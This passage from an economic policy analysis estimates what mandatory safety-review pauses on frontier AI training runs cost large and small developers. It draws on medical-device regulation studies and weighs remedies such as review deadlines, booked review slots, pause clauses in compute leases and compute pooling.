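However, wages are a poor guide to the cost of a hold. Cottier and colleagues used a median of $330,000 a year for a researcher's pay and equity. At that rate, 500 employees cost $165 million a year, and 1.34% to 3.33% of that is $2.2 million to $5.5 million. One 14-day hold costs at least nine times as much, nearly all of it for accelerators. The study is therefore useful for estimating the cost of preparing for a review, but not for determining which developers lose most from the hold itself.

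Studies of medical devices come closer because they measure delay. *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2014) examined American approvals from 1977 to 2007. The first company to introduce a new type of device spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than the next company. The share of financially constrained companies was 25 to 52% lower among these pioneers than among the companies that followed.

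The published version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), estimates that the extra delay adds more than 7% to the cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Fierce Biotech's *Study* gives the amount as $6.7 million on top of an average of $94 million.

The example hold is in a similar range, costing 14% of the run's $360 million of accelerator time. Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the computing of its final run, which would make the hold 3.5% to 12% of all the computing. A delay of this size might therefore discourage developers short of money from attempting frontier runs. Stern's comparison doesn't prove that the delay kept such companies away, since they have other reasons not to go first.

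The first AI developer to build a model with a new ability is usually a market leader. If examiners took 34% longer over that model, a 14-day hold would last almost 19 days and cost the leader another $17 million. Stern found that the delay for pioneering devices had little to do with the technology's novelty and more to do with unclear procedures. Reviews of later devices became about 40% shorter once the regulator had published formal guidance. Earlier studies of drugs found instead that going first was an advantage, so neither result necessarily applies to AI.

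Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the US Food and Drug Administration relaxed its rules for some types of device but not others. Moving a device from the strictest class to the middle one cuts the average cost of approval from $75 million to $24 million. The $51 million saving happens to be almost the same as the cost of the example hold.

After these changes, patent filings for the affected devices tripled compared with similar devices. Entry rose tenfold among companies with no approved device and fourfold among those with approved devices of other types. The smallest and least experienced companies increased their innovation most. Rogers found no significant rise in serious injuries or deaths.

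Rogers offers two explanations that would also apply to AI. Companies learn how to get approval by doing it, so newcomers wait longer, and a company whose approval costs exceed its assets has to pay for outside finance. But the effect probably wouldn't be the same size in AI. The lighter rules removed clinical trials as well as waiting time, and approval made up most of the cost of a high-risk device, whereas the example hold is at most 14% of the cost of a model. Rogers also studied well-established products, and frontier models are not well established.

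Smaller medical device companies in Europe seem to wait only slightly longer than large ones once a review begins. Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev (2026), in *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, report a voluntary industry survey in which technical document reviews for diagnostic tests took a median of 8.3 months for large manufacturers and 9.3 months for smaller ones. For other devices, the medians were 13.7 and 14.3 months. If reviews of small AI developers took longer by the same proportions, a 14-day hold would last 14.6 to 15.7 days and cost $2 million to $6 million more.

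The wait before the review begins varied more. Smaller device makers waited three months and large ones six, but in one sample of diagnostics companies the smaller ones waited 8.8 months and the large ones 5.4. Azamatov and colleagues suggest that the completeness of a company's file may matter more than the company's size. They also warn that a shortage of review bodies has created long queues, which favour larger firms because they can afford to wait.

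### How holds can hurt the leader

Small developers may never face a hold, because most proposals apply only above a compute threshold. At the example's speed and price, 10^26 operations take 69 million chip-hours and cost $208 million. A rule like the one in *Certified Safe* would not apply to a company whose final run costs less than that. The start-up could avoid the hold by planning a 57-day run instead of a 100-day one, though it would give up more than 40% of its training.

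Belfield argues that only a few companies can train at the frontier, and only once or twice a year, so the rules would affect almost no one else. That depends on governments raising the threshold over time, as Belfield expects them to. If the amount of computing a dollar buys keeps growing by 35% a year, reaching a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations will cost $85 million after three years, down from $208 million. A rule aimed at the largest companies would then cover many smaller ones.

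Training is also so expensive that a hold excludes few additional companies. Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A single hold raises the cost of the example run from $360 million to $410 million, so in this simple case it excludes only companies that could afford the lower figure but not the higher one. Repeated holds would exclude more, since four cost $202 million.

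Leading developers also lose more sales while they wait. The next table adds this delay cost to the earlier figures. It uses assumed revenue figures, and it also assumes that the model's earning period has a fixed end date and that half of the added revenue is profit.

| | Run uses a quarter of the fleet | Run uses 60% of the fleet | Start-up with one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue the model adds per year | $10 billion | $1 billion | $100 million |
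| Accelerator cost after redeployment | $27.7 million | $45.4 million | $50.4 million |
| Delay cost over 14 days | $191.8 million | $19.2 million | $1.9 million |
| Total | $219.5 million | $64.5 million | $52.3 million |
| Total as a share of cash | 1.1% | 1.3% | 8.7% |

The first developer now loses more than four times as much as the start-up. The first and second developers bear almost the same burden, but the start-up's is still about eight times as heavy. The estimate of the start-up's delay cost may also be too low, because investors may be waiting for this model before investing more.

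If every developer has to wait, the largest regains its advantage. With a one-year earning period and a 10% discount rate, the delay cost falls to about a tenth, and the burdens of the first two developers become 0.23% and 0.95%. A hold on everyone therefore favours larger developers more than a hold on the leader alone does.

Followers can catch up while the leader is on hold, but they may lose the gain at their own reviews. Suppose a challenger is 21 days behind. The leader's 14-day hold cuts the gap to seven days, and the challenger's own 14-day hold returns it to 21. The challenger keeps any of this gain only if it is exempt or has a shorter review. If the regulator publishes guidance after the first case and later reviews take 40% less time, the final gap is about 15 days.

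The developers most at risk are challengers near the frontier that have just enough money for a large run. Firms far below the frontier don't have to stop, and they may benefit if paused developers rent out accelerators cheaply. But a hold can still hurt them if it delays a frontier model their products depend on.

### Making the burden more equal

A snapshot review reduces the inequality as well as the cost. At a 5% chance of failure, its expected cost in accelerator time is $2.5 million for each of the three developers, because none of them has idle accelerators to redeploy. That is 0.4% of the start-up's cash, although a failed review would still cost it the full 8.4%.

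If training has to stop, a binding deadline for the review helps the start-up most. Without one, it may need $108 million in reserve for a possible 30-day hold. A 14-day limit would free $57.6 million of that, nearly a tenth of its cash. The regulator would need more staff to meet the deadline, but 20 extra examiners at $330,000 each would cost $6.6 million a year, less than the cost of idling the example cluster for two days.

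The European Union has adopted such deadlines for medical device reviews. From February 2027, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) limits the length of each stage of a review and, according to Azamatov and colleagues, the number of interruptions. Review bodies must warn a manufacturer if costs will exceed the estimate by more than 10%, according to Mondaq's *EU implements new rules on uniform procedural requirements for notified body assessments*.

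Nobody can yet tell how well the European limits work, but two of the rules are useful for AI. Review bodies have to publish their actual times and costs every year, and they can't refuse a certificate because the deadline has passed, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *EU moves to align notified bodies practices under the MDR and IVDR*. The second rule prevents an overstretched reviewer from clearing its backlog by refusing applications, which matters for AI because a paused developer would also need permission to resume training. The time limit should start when the developer hands over the snapshot, since starting it at the first test would leave out time spent in the queue.

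Developers could also book a review slot before the run begins, which would help the start-up match its lease to the review. Runs often fall behind schedule, and one that loses 5% of its time to faults reaches its 50-day mark two or three days late, so the examiners would sometimes have to wait. But a team of 20 examiners costs only about $18,000 a day, compared with $3.6 million for the cluster. To stop large developers from reserving every date, the regulator could tie each slot to a registered run and forbid transfers.

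Without slots, the cost of a pause depends on a developer's place in the queue. If the start-up reaches its hold point five days after a larger developer and there is only one review team, it waits nine days before its own 14-day review begins. The wait costs $32.4 million, or 5.4% of its cash. A first-come, first-served queue can still favour large developers, because a company with several runs a year will often be ahead of a company with one. Allowing each company only one place in the queue at a time would prevent that.

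A regulator that tried to minimize the total cost would always review the leader first. By the figures in the last table, a 14-day wait costs the leader $219.5 million and the start-up $52.3 million. However, the leader's total includes sales that would only shift to its rivals, and the comparison ignores the chance that the wait bankrupts the start-up. A second review team would avoid the choice and cost far less than the $167 million difference.

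Compute contracts could include a pause clause that suspends the rent during a hold. The supplier would then bear the loss and charge for the risk in advance. If its r is 0.30, the same as for a renter that sublets, it recovers $15.1 million and loses $35.3 million. If the hold is certain, the supplier will add about $0.29 to the price of each chip-hour over the 100-day lease to cover that loss, and the start-up will save only the $15.1 million. If there is a one-in-ten chance of a hold, the clause costs about three cents per chip-hour and works as insurance.

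For a start-up on a fixed lease, the right to keep the cluster for another 14 days at the original price may be worth more. It saves $50.4 million compared with a short-notice price of $6. The supplier has to delay its next customer or find other machines, which is easier for a large cloud company. Big developers could negotiate such a right, so a standard clause required by the regulator would mainly help small ones. Compensation for wrongful halts wouldn't replace the right to extend, because most halts would be lawful.

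Developers could also pool capacity, so that a paused company lends its accelerators to the others and gets computing time back later. If the start-up lends its cluster for 12 days and receives credit for 80% of the hours, it recovers $34.6 million and its cost falls to $15.8 million, or 2.6% of its cash. The credits are useful only if other members have spare accelerators when the start-up needs them. Someone would also have to run the pool, keep each company's models and data secure, and ensure the work suits the available chips.

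The largest developers would probably use most of the start-up's hours in a pool because they have the most work waiting, and they could use them to train rival models. The operator could offer the hours first to universities or to companies below the compute threshold, but these users may not have enough work ready for 50,000 accelerators at short notice, and the start-up would earn no credit for unused hours.
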